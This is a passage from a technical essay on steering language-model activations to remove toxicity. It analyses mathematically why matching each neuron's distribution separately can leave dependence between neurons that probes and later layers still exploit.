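where P_S refers to steered toxic inputs and P_T to non-toxic ones. The last difference is at most TV, and it reaches TV when A contains exactly the vectors at which the steered toxic density is the higher of the two. The best balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use this formula in work on fairness, where the aim is to stop classifiers from recovering an attribute such as race. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives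 the equivalent formula for the error rate.

The formula gives an upper bound on the accuracy of any probe, whereas testing one probe shows only that the best probe is at least that accurate. This matters in adversarial training, where an encoder learns to defeat a chosen type of classifier. Balunović and colleagues found that larger classifiers, or classifiers of another type, could still recover the attribute from several encoders trained this way.

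The distance can be as large as 1. Nelsen describes two extreme copulas for a pair of variables, one in which the two ranks are always equal and one in which they always add up to 1. If toxic activations follow the first and non-toxic activations the second, the result is a continuous version of the two switches, and a probe that uses both neurons is always right.

A similar result holds for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) proves that when two joint distributions have the same marginals, the KL divergence between them equals the divergence between their copulas. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2023) give a relevant example in *Deep into The Domain Shift*, a paper about adapting models to new datasets. They start with two independent Gaussian variables, each with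 mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting one mean by 1 produces a KL divergence of 1/2 from the original distribution. Keeping both marginals and introducing a correlation of about 0.795 also produces a divergence of 1/2. Per-neuron matching would remove all of the divergence caused by the shifted mean but none of the divergence caused by the correlation.

Matching each neuron's distribution can also make the classes easier to separate. Suppose two neurons' activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 0.44 on toxic inputs, and jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9 on non-toxic ones. Before steering, the best probe has a balanced accuracy of about 72%. Exact matching multiplies the toxic activations by about 1.5, which raises their variance to 1, and the best probe then reaches about 76%. Accuracy rises because the non-toxic points lie close to the line where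 the two activations are equal, and scaling up the toxic activations moves more of the toxic points away from that line.

### Two neurons with opposite correlations

Per-neuron matching can leave the distance between the toxic and non-toxic joint distributions unchanged. Suppose two Gaussian neurons, A and B, each have mean 0 and variance 1 on both toxic and non-toxic inputs, but their correlation is +0.8 on toxic inputs and −0.8 on non-toxic ones. Each neuron already has its target distribution, so the exact map sends every activation to itself and steering has no effect at any strength.

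At a point (a, b), the toxic density divided by the non-toxic density is

exp(2 · 0.8 · ab / (1 − 0.8²)) = exp(4.44ab).

This exceeds 1 exactly when a and b have the same sign. The best probe of any kind therefore multiplies the two activations and outputs "toxic" if the product is positive.

Its accuracy follows from a picture. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two arrows, where the cosine of the angle between the arrows is ρ. The projections have opposite signs when the point lies in one of two wedges, which together take up a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. The probability of equal signs is therefore

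1 − arccos(ρ)/π = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

or 79.5% for ρ = 0.8. On non-toxic inputs the signs differ with the same probability, so 79.5% is also the balanced accuracy. The total variation distance is 0.59.

Simpler probes recover less:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 50% |
| A + B is above 0.99 | 62.1% |
| A + B is above 0.99 or below −0.99 | 74.2% |
| A and B have the same sign | 79.5% |

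The sum's standard deviation is 1.90 on toxic inputs and 0.63 on non-toxic ones, so values far from zero suggest toxicity. A single cutoff catches only the large positive values. No linear rule with one cutoff beats 62.1%, because no other weighted sum has a larger ratio between its standard deviations in the two classes. Logistic regression wouldn't find even the 62.1% rule, because both class means are zero and the activations are therefore linearly guarded.

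A correlation of 0.8 is large. The best probe reaches 59.7% accuracy with correlations of +0.3 and −0.3, and only 53.2% with +0.1 and −0.1. If correlations in real networks differed this little between the classes, a probe that read only two neurons could barely distinguish the classes after per-neuron matching.

### A thousand weakly correlated neurons

But a layer has thousands of neurons, and small differences in the dependence between them add up. Suppose 1,000 Gaussian neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. On toxic inputs, every pair has correlation 0.01, and on non-toxic inputs, the neurons are independent. Per-neuron matching again changes nothing, and a probe that uses only two neurons has a balanced accuracy of at most 50.2%.

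The variance of the sum of n such neurons is

n + n(n − 1)ρ.

The first term comes from the neurons' individual variances and the second from the covariances between pairs. With 1,000 neurons there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so the second term is 9,990 on toxic inputs even though each pair contributes only 0.01. The variance of the sum is therefore 10,990 on toxic inputs and 1,000 on non-toxic ones. A probe that classifies an input as toxic when the sum is more than about 51 away from zero is right on 62% of toxic inputs and 90% of non-toxic ones, a balanced accuracy of 76%.

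| Neurons in the sum | Variance of the sum, toxic ÷ non-toxic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 58.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 76.0% |
| 5,000 | 50.99 | 86.7% |

The best possible probe does slightly better than the sum because it can also use the 999 directions perpendicular to the sum, where the variance is 0.99 on toxic inputs and 1 on non-toxic ones. Those directions alone would give about 54% accuracy.

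This accumulation also affects the total variation distance between distributions, not only sums. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) explains that for Gaussians with mean zero and covariance matrices close to the identity, this distance depends on the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds on the distance that lie within a constant factor of each other. If two distributions over n neurons differ by ρ in the correlation of every pair, the norm is about nρ. A layer with ten times as many neurons therefore needs differences only a tenth as large to leave roughly the same distance.

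The correlations don't need to share a sign. Suppose each pair has correlation +0.01 or −0.01 at random on toxic inputs. The plain sum then has nearly the same variance in both classes, so it barely helps to tell them apart. But the Frobenius norm is the same as before, and the difference now spreads over many directions that each provide some independent evidence. An ideal probe given all 499,500 signs would be right more than 99% of the time. A real probe would have to estimate those signs from data, whereas with a shared correlation of 0.01 it has to find only one direction.

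So even if every pairwise correlation looks small, much information may remain. The examples are also idealized. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and only measurement can show how much the dependence between them differs between toxic and non-toxic text.

### Maps that don't preserve order

The invariance theorem requires strictly increasing maps, and not all steering maps are strictly increasing. Linear-AcT normally meets the condition within the range of its sample because it gets its slope by regressing one sorted list of activations on another. Sorted lists rise together, so the slope is positive unless the target list is constant. Learning the slope by gradient descent, as LinEAS does, doesn't guarantee that it is positive unless the training enforces it.

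A slope of zero replaces a neuron's activation with a constant and destroys all the information it carried. In the Gaussian pair, doing this to A on every input would leave a probe with only B, which is useless by itself. In the 1,000-neuron example, doing this to one neuron would leave 999 others and an accuracy still about 76%. If the method edits only toxic inputs, the constant instead identifies those inputs as toxic, because a continuous neuron almost never produces exactly that value on non-toxic text.

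A negative slope reverses a neuron's ranks. In the copula density it replaces u_j with 1 − u_j, as *MIND* (2021) notes in a proof. This can remove a difference that no increasing map can remove. In the Gaussian pair, changing the sign of A on toxic inputs turns their correlation from +0.8 into −0.8 and leaves both marginals unchanged, so the two classes become identical. Standard fitting wouldn't produce this sign change, because the identity already matches the marginals. A transport map moves values as little as possible, so it would stay at the identity, where the LinEAS loss is also zero.

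Reversing the signs of neurons' activations can make the correlations in two classes match only in special cases. If three neurons have pairwise correlations of +0.4 in one class and −0.4 in the other, reversing one neuron changes the sign of two correlations, and no combination of reversals changes all three. *MIND* proves that reversals don't change the entropy of the copula, which measures the total strength of the dependence, so they also can't help if the neurons are correlated in one class and independent in the other.

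Activation Transport can also break the order of activations at the edges of its range. In the earlier example, the map 0.8a − 1 applied only between 2 and 8, the smallest and largest source values. An activation of 2 becomes 0.6, while an activation of 1.9 is outside the range and stays at 1.9, so their order reverses. Distinct activations can also become equal, since 3.625 maps to 1.9 as well. This affects few inputs for any one neuron. If the fitting sample has 500 sentences, the average activation on a new sentence from the same distribution falls outside the range with probability 2/501, or about 0.4%, though activations on single tokens fall outside it more often.

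Some layers clip activations by replacing every negative value with zero, and a steering map may do the same. Clipping loses the order among the negative values but not necessarily the information about the class. If a layer clips both neurons of the Gaussian pair at zero on all inputs, a probe can still classify an input as toxic when both activations are positive or both are zero. This gives the same classifications as the sign rule did before clipping, so accuracy stays at 79.5%.

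Exact matching may be impossible for neurons that often output exactly zero. Suppose a neuron is zero on 70% of toxic inputs and 40% of non-toxic ones. Any function of its activation sends all the zeros to the same value, so it cannot turn the first distribution into the second. A method could make a random subset of the zeros positive, but choosing them separately for each neuron adds noise that blurs the pattern of which neurons are zero together, removing some of the dependence between neurons.

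## When matching each neuron separately is enough

Exact per-neuron matching removes all signs of toxicity from the activations if the toxic and non-toxic activations have the same copula. It can also be enough when the copulas differ, if whatever uses the activations afterwards is unaffected by the difference.

### Conditions on the activations

Toxic and non-toxic sentences share a copula when the neurons' ranks vary together in the same way on both, even if the neurons are strongly correlated. A shared copula is at least partly plausible, because grammar, sentence length and topic make neurons vary together in both kinds of text. But the two copulas have to agree closely. In the earlier example with a thousand neurons, a probe still had 76% accuracy when every correlation differed by 0.01.

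One way to get a shared copula is for the neurons to be independent within each class. Language models probably don't meet this condition, although the evidence is less direct than it looks. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the participation ratio of activations in small language models whose vectors have 768 entries. This ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It would be 768 if the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variances. Oskin found a ratio of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last.

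However, unequal variances also lower the participation ratio. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes large models in which a few neurons reach values up to 20 times larger than any other neuron's. If one of 768 neurons had 20 times the standard deviation of each of the others, the participation ratio would be 8.5 even if all the neurons were independent. Oskin's figure also comes from ordinary text. If toxicity shifts many neurons at once, they will be correlated across a mixture of toxic and non-toxic text even if they are independent within each class.

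Another sufficient condition is that the classes differ only by shifts and rescalings of single neurons. If Y is a non-toxic activation vector, this means that toxic vectors have the distribution of

(c₁ + s₁Y₁, …, c_d + s_dY_d), with every s_j > 0.

These maps are increasing, so the copula is the same in both classes. The map for each neuron is also a straight line, so Linear-AcT would recover it from a large enough sample. If every s_j is 1, shifting the mean is enough. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that steering by a difference in means implicitly assumes that the two classes have equal covariances. When two Gaussian distributions have different covariances, the optimal map multiplies the activations by a matrix, which generally mixes neurons.

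It is easy to think of a concept that breaks this condition. Suppose toxicity adds S·v to the activations, where v is a fixed vector and the strength S varies from sentence to sentence, independently of everything else. If S were constant, this would be a pure shift. Because it varies, it raises the covariance of neurons i and j by

Var(S) · vᵢvⱼ.

Mildly toxic sentences shift all the affected neurons a little and very toxic ones shift them all a lot, so their activations are correlated. Rescaling each neuron separately generally doesn't remove this correlation. The exception is when v lies along a single neuron, because every product vᵢvⱼ with i ≠ j is then zero.

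### Conditions on whatever reads the activations

Some quantities don't depend on the copula at all. If g₁, …, g_d are functions of one neuron each, then

E[g₁(X₁) + … + g_d(X_d)] = E[g₁(X₁)] + … + E[g_d(X_d)],

and each term on the right depends on only one marginal. Exact matching therefore equalizes the average of any weighted sum of activations, the average number of neurons above a threshold, and the average squared length of the activation vector.

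No other functions have this property. To see why for two neurons, take any two values a and a′ of the first and b and b′ of the second. One distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of the points (a, b) and (a′, b′), while another puts 1/2 on each of (a, b′) and (a′, b). Both have the same marginals, as the two switches did. If the average of f depends only on the marginals, then

f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b).

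If we hold a′ and b′ fixed and solve for f(a, b), we get a function of a plus a function of b. With more than two neurons, the same argument applies to each pair while the other neurons stay fixed.

Exactly matching each neuron's distribution across the two classes gives a stronger guarantee than linear guardedness. Equal marginals imply equal means and hence linear guardedness, but the proof in *LEACE* extends to any predictor that sums functions of single neurons, even nonlinear ones, because its average output is the same in both classes. Matching only the means doesn't protect against these predictors, because they can use a difference in a single neuron's variance. A naive Bayes classifier is one such predictor, since it adds up the evidence from each neuron as though the neurons were independent. After exact matching, no neuron contributes any evidence, so the classifier always outputs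 the base rate.

As with linear guardedness, the guarantee covers convex losses and not the number of mistakes, so a linear rule can still classify almost every sentence correctly. Suppose a layer has ten on/off units. On non-toxic sentences, exactly one unit is on, chosen at random. On toxic sentences, all ten are on together one time in ten, and otherwise all are off. Each unit is on with probability 1/10 in both classes, so the marginals match and the average number of active units is 1 in both. But the rule "call the sentence toxic if the sum is below 0.5" is right on every non-toxic sentence and on 90% of toxic ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. With a hundred units and probabilities of 1/100, the balanced accuracy rises to 99.5%.

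Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule. A weight that improves the prediction on the nine toxic sentences with every unit off makes it badly wrong on the one with all ten on, and that loss cancels the gain. Someone who searched directly for a good cutoff would find the rule immediately.

### Marginals compared with means and covariances

Matching the means and the full covariance matrix also matches the correlations that per-neuron matching misses, such as the opposite correlations in the earlier Gaussian pair. But it doesn't match the shape of each neuron's distribution, so it isn't a stronger criterion.

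For example, suppose a neuron's activation on toxic sentences follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative and has a long tail of high values. On non-toxic sentences its distribution is the mirror image, never above 2 and with a long tail of low values. Both distributions have mean 1 and variance 1. If all other neurons are independent of this one and have the same joint distribution in both classes, the two classes already have the same means and covariances. A probe that uses only this neuron still has a balanced accuracy of 77%. The exact quantile map would reduce that to 50%.

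Applying the theorem on equal means to functions of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, shows what each criterion protects against:

| What agrees between the classes | Predictors that can't beat a constant guess under a convex loss | A difference that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Weighted sums of activations | One neuron's variance |
| Marginals | Sums of one-neuron functions | A correlation |
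| Means and covariances | Weighted sums of activations, their squares and their pairwise products | The shape of one neuron's distribution |
| Marginals and covariances | Sums of one-neuron functions and pairwise products | Dependence among three neurons |
| Joint distribution | All predictors | None |

Two classes can still be distinguishable when both their marginals and covariances match. Suppose there are three switches, with an even number on in toxic sentences and an odd number on in non-toxic ones, and the four possible patterns in each class are equally likely. In both classes, each switch is on half the time and any two switches are independent, so all marginals and covariances agree. But counting the active switches identifies the class with certainty.

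The criteria can be ranked in two special cases. The first is when the activations are jointly Gaussian in both classes. The mean and covariance then determine the whole distribution, so matching them is enough. The second is when each neuron is adjusted with a straight-line map. This corrects the mean and most of the variance, but covariance matching corrects both too. The advantage of matching marginals in the exponential example requires the exact quantile map, which Linear-AcT and LinEAS only approximate.

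### Matching in every direction

Matching one-dimensional distributions would be enough if it covered every direction. The distribution along a direction w is the distribution of the weighted sum w·X. The Cramér–Wold theorem, from 1936, states that two joint distributions are equal if they agree along every direction. The proof is short. A distribution is determined by its characteristic function,

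φ(t) = E[exp(i t·X)],

where t ranges over all vectors. The value at t depends only on the distribution of t·X, which is the distribution along the direction of t. If the distributions agree along every direction, their characteristic functions agree everywhere.

Per-neuron matching covers d of these directions, the neuron axes. The number of additional directions needed depends on the kind of distribution. For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussians, Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022) show in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* that agreement along (d² + d)/2 well-chosen directions is enough, and that no smaller set works. One such set is the neuron axes plus the sum of every pair of neurons. The reason is easiest to see for Gaussians, where the variance of A + B includes the covariance of A and B. For two neurons, the set has three directions, and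 in the Gaussian pair the difference appears along A + B but not along the two neuron axes.

In general, two distributions can agree along any finite number of directions and still differ. Fraiman and colleagues cite constructions that, for any finite set of directions, give a non-Gaussian distribution that agrees with a Gaussian along all of them. They also cite a result that two distributions with thin enough tails, such as those of bounded activations, are equal if they agree along a set of directions that a random draw would hit with positive probability. So if the joint distributions of bounded activations still differ after per-neuron matching, they will almost certainly differ along a randomly drawn direction.

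But that difference may be too small to matter. In the thousand-neuron example, the variance along a random direction is usually between 0.99 and 1.03 on toxic inputs, compared with 1 on non-toxic ones. Along the sum of all the neurons, the variance on toxic inputs is 10.99. A method that added a few random directions to the neuron axes would therefore almost certainly miss that direction.

### Whether the neuron axes are special

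If toxicity lay along a few neuron axes, the d neuron axes might be the right directions to match. In one example, a thousand independent neurons each have variance 1 on non-toxic sentences. Toxic sentences add a Gaussian concept strength with variance 10.1 along one direction, and a mean shift has already removed its average effect. Before any further matching, the best probe is 76% accurate, whichever direction that is.

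If the concept lies along one neuron, that neuron's variance is 11.1 and matching it removes the concept completely. If the concept is spread equally over all thousand neurons, each neuron's variance rises by about 1% and each pair of neurons gains a correlation of 0.01. Per-neuron matching corrects the variances but leaves the correlations, so a probe that uses the sum of the activations is still 76% accurate. The two cases differ only by a rotation, so whether the method works here depends only on the choice of axes.

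We have good theoretical reason to think that many axes in a language model are arbitrary. Most of these models pass information between layers through the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to through matrices. We can therefore rotate the whole stream, put the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with different neurons. Elhage and colleagues did this to a trained model whose normalization doesn't depend on the axes, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with random rotations built in, and these performed as well as ordinary ones.

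A plain mean shift gives the same result in the rotated model, because the difference between the class means rotates with everything else. Linear-AcT also corrects each neuron's spread, and that correction doesn't give the same result after rotation, so two copies of a model that produce exactly the same text could respond differently to it.

In practice, training favors some axes. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model took extreme values, which wouldn't happen if the axes were random. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reported that the effect disappeared in a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

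De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each residual-stream neuron in one model to the most correlated neuron in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 across 12 pairs of models, and rotating the axes at random lowered it to 0.25, a small drop that appeared in every pair. Individual neurons also tracked linguistic features such as grammaticality and emotional tone slightly better than random directions did. But the best rotation the researchers found did far better than the original axes on every comparison. The axes therefore carry some meaning, though most concepts lie along other directions.

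One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. If this is right, most concepts can't have a neuron to themselves, and a concept that varies in strength will produce correlations between neurons that per-neuron matching doesn't remove.

The case for neuron axes is stronger inside the feed-forward part of each layer (the MLP), where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so a rotation would change what the model computes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of these inner units were about a hundred times smaller than sets drawn from the outputs of the same MLPs. With a better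 method for ranking the units, about 200 of them reproduced the behavior almost perfectly.

But the steering methods mostly intervene elsewhere. On toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues got their best results at normalization layers in Gemma2-2B and attention outputs in Llama3-8B, both of which share the residual stream's axes. Per-neuron matching may still work there because, as the near-tie between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT suggested, most of the effect comes from correcting the means, which doesn't depend on the axes.

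The LinEAS experiments give some evidence on the other side. Rodríguez and colleagues used a penalty that left most neurons unchanged, and editing about 1% of the neurons in Qwen-7B reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them. Toxicity may be concentrated in those neurons. It may also be spread widely, with a large change to a few neurons being enough to change the output, in which case the other 99% still carry it.

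One could also train the model to suit the method. Oskin trained small models with a penalty on the average products between different coordinates, measured along randomly chosen axes, and the models adopted those axes with no loss of quality. Using the neuron axes instead might make the neurons nearly uncorrelated. That would fall short of independence within each class, but would bring the model closer to a condition under which per-neuron matching is enough.

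### The number of correlations

The practical argument for stopping at marginals is that there are too many correlations to estimate. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the width of the 2B model as 2,304. One layer therefore has 2,304 marginals and

2,304 × 2,303 / 2 = 2,653,056

pairwise correlations. Adding the two numbers gives 2,655,360, the number of directions that Fraiman and colleagues require for elliptical distributions. The neuron axes are less than a tenth of a percent of them.

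With 32 sentences, the estimated correlation between two independent neurons typically differs from zero by about 0.18. If all 2,304 neurons were independent, about 130,000 pairs would show a correlation beyond ±0.35 by chance. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.01 from zero in a single pair takes around 40,000 sentences.

The errors also add up across the matrix. A true difference of 0.01 in every pair's correlation has a Frobenius norm of 23, while the sampling error from 32 sentences has a norm of about 400. A map that corrected every estimated correlation would mostly be correcting noise, and would probably damage the model. The *LEACE* experiments, which needed full covariance matrices, used about four million tokens of ordinary text for each model.

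The estimates of each neuron's distribution aren't precise either, since 32 sentences leave each mean uncertain by about 0.18 standard deviations. But an error in one neuron's map doesn't affect the other neurons in that layer.

These figures are for correcting every correlation without assuming any pattern in them. A difference that lies mainly along one direction is much easier to estimate. If every pair of Gemma's 2,304 neurons had a correlation of 0.01 on toxic sentences and zero on the others, the variance of their sum would be 24 times as high on toxic sentences. Someone who knew to look at the sum could estimate that variance to within about 25% from 32 sentences, but knowing which direction to look at would be difficult.

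With only a few dozen sentences and no idea of that direction, it is sensible to match only the marginals. But this is a poor reason to claim that correlations between neurons don't matter, because someone examining the steered model may have more data. A probe trained on 100,000 sentences can use correlations that couldn't be measured from the few dozen used to fit the map.

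## How later layers can read dependence between neurons

Each later layer of a network combines neuron activations, just as a probe does. If the correlation between two neurons differs between toxic and non-toxic text, their combined activation can have a different distribution in the two classes, even when each neuron alone has the same distribution in both.

### From a correlation to an average

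In the Gaussian pair, neurons A and B have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation ρ of +0.8 on toxic inputs and −0.8 on non-toxic ones. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes A + B. Its variance is

Var(A + B) = 1 + 1 + 2ρ,

which is 3.6 on toxic inputs and 0.4 on non-toxic ones. A single multiplication by a weight matrix has turned a difference in dependence into a difference in a marginal.

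The average of A + B is still zero in both classes. But many networks next apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The average output of a ReLU on a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), which is 0.76 for toxic inputs and 0.25 for non-toxic ones. The class means now differ, so by the theorem on linear guardedness, a linear probe can beat a constant guess on this layer, although none could on the layer before.

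A bias makes the neuron more selective. If it computes ReLU(A + B − 2), its output is positive on about 15% of toxic inputs and on fewer than 0.1% of non-toxic ones. Four ReLU neurons are enough to reproduce the best possible probe, because

ReLU(A + B) + ReLU(−A − B) − ReLU(A − B) − ReLU(B − A) = |A + B| − |A − B|,

and the right side is positive exactly when A and B have the same sign. That rule is right 79.5% of the time.

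In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) describe this as how feed-forward networks generally process such differences. The weight matrix converts covariances into variances, and the nonlinear function converts variances into means. They tested this on a task much like the Gaussian pair. Each class consists of two round clusters in opposite quadrants, so each coordinate has the same distribution in both classes and per-neuron matching would change nothing. The best possible accuracy is 97.5%, and networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons reached at least 91%, even when trained on only each class's mean and covariance.

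A later layer can also turn differences that don't appear in the covariances into differences in means. In the earlier example with three switches, an even number are on in toxic sentences and an odd number in non-toxic ones. A neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 2) outputs 1 when all three switches are on and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0 on toxic sentences and 1/4 on non-toxic ones.

But the weights have to point in a suitable direction. In the example with a thousand neurons, every pair has correlation 0.01 on toxic inputs and 0 on non-toxic ones. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weights and the direction in which all thousand weights are equal. If the weights have length 1, the variance of the weighted sum on toxic inputs is

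0.99 + 10c²,

compared with 1 on non-toxic inputs. With c = 0.1 this is only 1.09, so a large difference in dependence can pass through a layer with almost no effect on any single neuron's marginal.

### Gates, attention and normalization

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, combines neurons in several other ways. The feed-forward layers in models such as Gemma and Llama are gated. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the activations, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the results. If one sum is A, the other is B and the nonlinear function is a ReLU, the average output is

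E[ReLU(A) · B] = ρ/2,

or +0.4 on toxic inputs and −0.4 on non-toxic ones. The smoother functions that these models actually use, GELU and SiLU, give the same averages. Two gated units can compute the product AB exactly, since ReLU(A) · B + ReLU(−A) · (−B) = AB. A gated layer can therefore turn a correlation into a difference in means without first forming a sum like A + B.

Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, also multiplies activations. Each token's vector produces a query and a key, and the score that decides how much token x attends to token y is the inner product of x's query with y's key. Written out, the score is

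Σₐ Σ_b M_ab xₐ y_b,

where the matrix M comes from the model's weights. This is a weighted sum of products of two activations, and its average depends on how they vary together. For example, suppose a token can attend either to itself, with score AB, or to an earlier token, with score 0. More than half its attention goes to itself exactly when A and B have the same sign, which happens on 79.5% of toxic inputs and 20.5% of non-toxic ones. When x and y are different tokens, the score depends on dependence across positions in the text, which matching each neuron's distribution doesn't control either.

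Most language models normalize an activation vector before a layer uses it, dividing it by its root-mean-square length. The marginals determine the average squared length, but the spread of the lengths also depends on how the neurons vary together. This makes no difference in the Gaussian pair, because reversing the sign of A turns one class into the other without changing any lengths. In the thousand-neuron example, the variance of the squared length is 2,200 on toxic inputs and 2,000 on non-toxic ones, a difference too small to matter much.

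Normalization matters more when the neurons share a scale. Suppose each of a thousand neurons is a standard Gaussian value multiplied by either √0.5 or √1.5, with equal probability. On toxic inputs the whole vector gets the same multiplier, while on non-toxic inputs each neuron gets its own. Each neuron then has the same distribution in both classes, and every correlation between neurons is zero. Normalization removes the shared multiplier from toxic vectors and leaves nearly Gaussian values. It barely changes non-toxic vectors, because their separate multipliers average out and give the vectors similar lengths. Before normalization, a ReLU applied to one neuron has an average output of 0.385 in both classes. After normalization, the average is 0.399 on toxic inputs and still 0.385 on non-toxic ones.

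### Matching again at the next layer

Steering methods that edit many layers can also correct these differences at later layers. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute A + B and A − B, and the method matches them before any nonlinear function. On toxic inputs, it divides A + B by 3 and multiplies A − B by 3, which gives both neurons their target variances. The two neurons are independent in both classes, so their joint distribution is now the same in both, and no probe on this layer can recover toxicity.

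With different weights, the same procedure achieves almost nothing. If the two neurons compute A and A + B, matching still divides A + B by 3. But rescaling doesn't change the correlation between the neurons, which is 0.95 on toxic inputs and 0.32 on non-toxic ones, so the best probe's accuracy falls only from 79.5% to about 78%. How much a second round of matching helps therefore depends on weights that were trained for other purposes.

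Each neuron in the next layer provides some information about the dependence in the layer before. If its weights are w and the covariance matrix of its inputs is Σ, its variance is wᵀΣw, which is one linear equation in the entries of Σ. With enough of these equations, one can solve for Σ. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how an AI model called Astra did this with an image classifier. Astra needed the statistics of real photographs but had none. The classifier's file contained the mean and variance of each first-layer channel, recorded during training, and Astra used these to solve for the covariance of the input.

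That classifier had 96 first-layer filters. A layer as wide as Gemma2-2B's has 2,304 neurons, which have 2,655,360 variances and covariances. Matching 2,304 neurons in the next layer fixes at most 2,304 combinations of these.

### Alternating matching with rotation

Researchers in image processing turned repeated one-dimensional matching into a method for matching whole distributions. Pitié, Kokaram and Dahyot (2007), in *Automated colour grading using colour distribution transfer*, wanted to give one film shot the colors of another. A pixel's color is a vector of three numbers, so the task is to carry one three-dimensional distribution onto another. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

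1. Choose a rotation of the axes.
2. Express the source and target points in the rotated axes.
3. Apply the exact quantile map Q(F(a)) along each axis.
4. Rotate the source points back.

Pitié and colleagues proved that with random rotations the source converges to the target when the target is a standard normal distribution, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. For other targets, they showed convergence by experiment. One can also reach other targets by mapping the source to the normal distribution and then applying the inverse of the map from the target to the normal distribution.

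The proof splits the KL divergence from the source to a standard normal target into two parts:

total divergence = dependence + sum of the one-axis divergences.

Matching along the axes removes the one-axis divergences and leaves the dependence unchanged. Rotation leaves the total unchanged, because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, but it can move some of the dependence into the one-axis divergences, where the next round of matching removes it. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation 0.8, the total is 0.51, all of it dependence in the original axes. Rotating by 45 degrees, which gives axes along A + B and A − B, moves all of it into the one-axis divergences. Pitié and colleagues found that 45 degrees was also the best second rotation on average for random pairs of two-dimensional distributions.

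*Iterative Gaussianization* (Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo, 2011) compares ways of choosing the rotations when the target is a standard normal. Random rotations took 14 rounds in two dimensions and 139 in sixteen. Rotating to the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, took 7 and 73. Unlike random rotations, however, this method can get stuck. If every coordinate is already standard normal and all correlations are zero, there is no rotation left to apply, even if the coordinates are dependent in some other way.

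The number of rounds needed becomes a serious problem in a layer of thousands of neurons. In *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations*, Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) proved that fitting a Gaussian distribution exactly in D dimensions takes at least (D + 1)/2 rounds, because a covariance matrix has D(D + 1)/2 free entries and each round can adjust D of them. A layer of 2,304 neurons would need at least 1,153 rounds, but Gemma2-2B has 26 layers. Draxler and colleagues also calculated that, close to convergence, each round multiplies the remaining divergence by about 1 − 2/(D + 2). At that rate, 26 rounds would remove about 2% of the divergence.

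Some data need far fewer rounds. In one experiment, the number of rounds stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew, because the added coordinates all depended on the same small core. For images of handwritten digits, the number rose with the resolution up to about 10 × 10 pixels and then leveled off. Language model activations may be more like these data than like a general Gaussian.

Well-chosen rotations would also reduce the number needed, and a single one is enough for a Gaussian. But good rotations are hard to find from limited data. Draxler and colleagues drew 60,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and searched for a direction in which the sample appeared to have two separate peaks. They found one, although the distribution has no such direction. A steering method that learned its rotations from a few dozen sentences would be much more prone to this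 error.

### How a transformer differs from these algorithms

Laparra and colleagues point out that each round of their method resembles a hidden layer of a neural network, since both combine a linear map with a function applied to each coordinate. Steering many layers of a model therefore looks a little like running their algorithm. But the algorithm can be run on new directions until every direction matches, whereas the model has fixed weights and a limited number of layers.

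Fixed weights may also make steering easier, because it doesn't have to match directions that the model never uses. Matching the output of every weight matrix would cover the weighted sums that the model computes, which could be enough to change its behavior even if other probes still succeeded. Current methods match neurons at only one or two places in each layer and leave the queries, keys and gates as they are.

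Residual connections also let information bypass the edits, because each block adds to the residual stream without removing what was there. If A and B are in the stream and a method matches the output of a block that computed A + B, the next block can still compute A + B from the original values.

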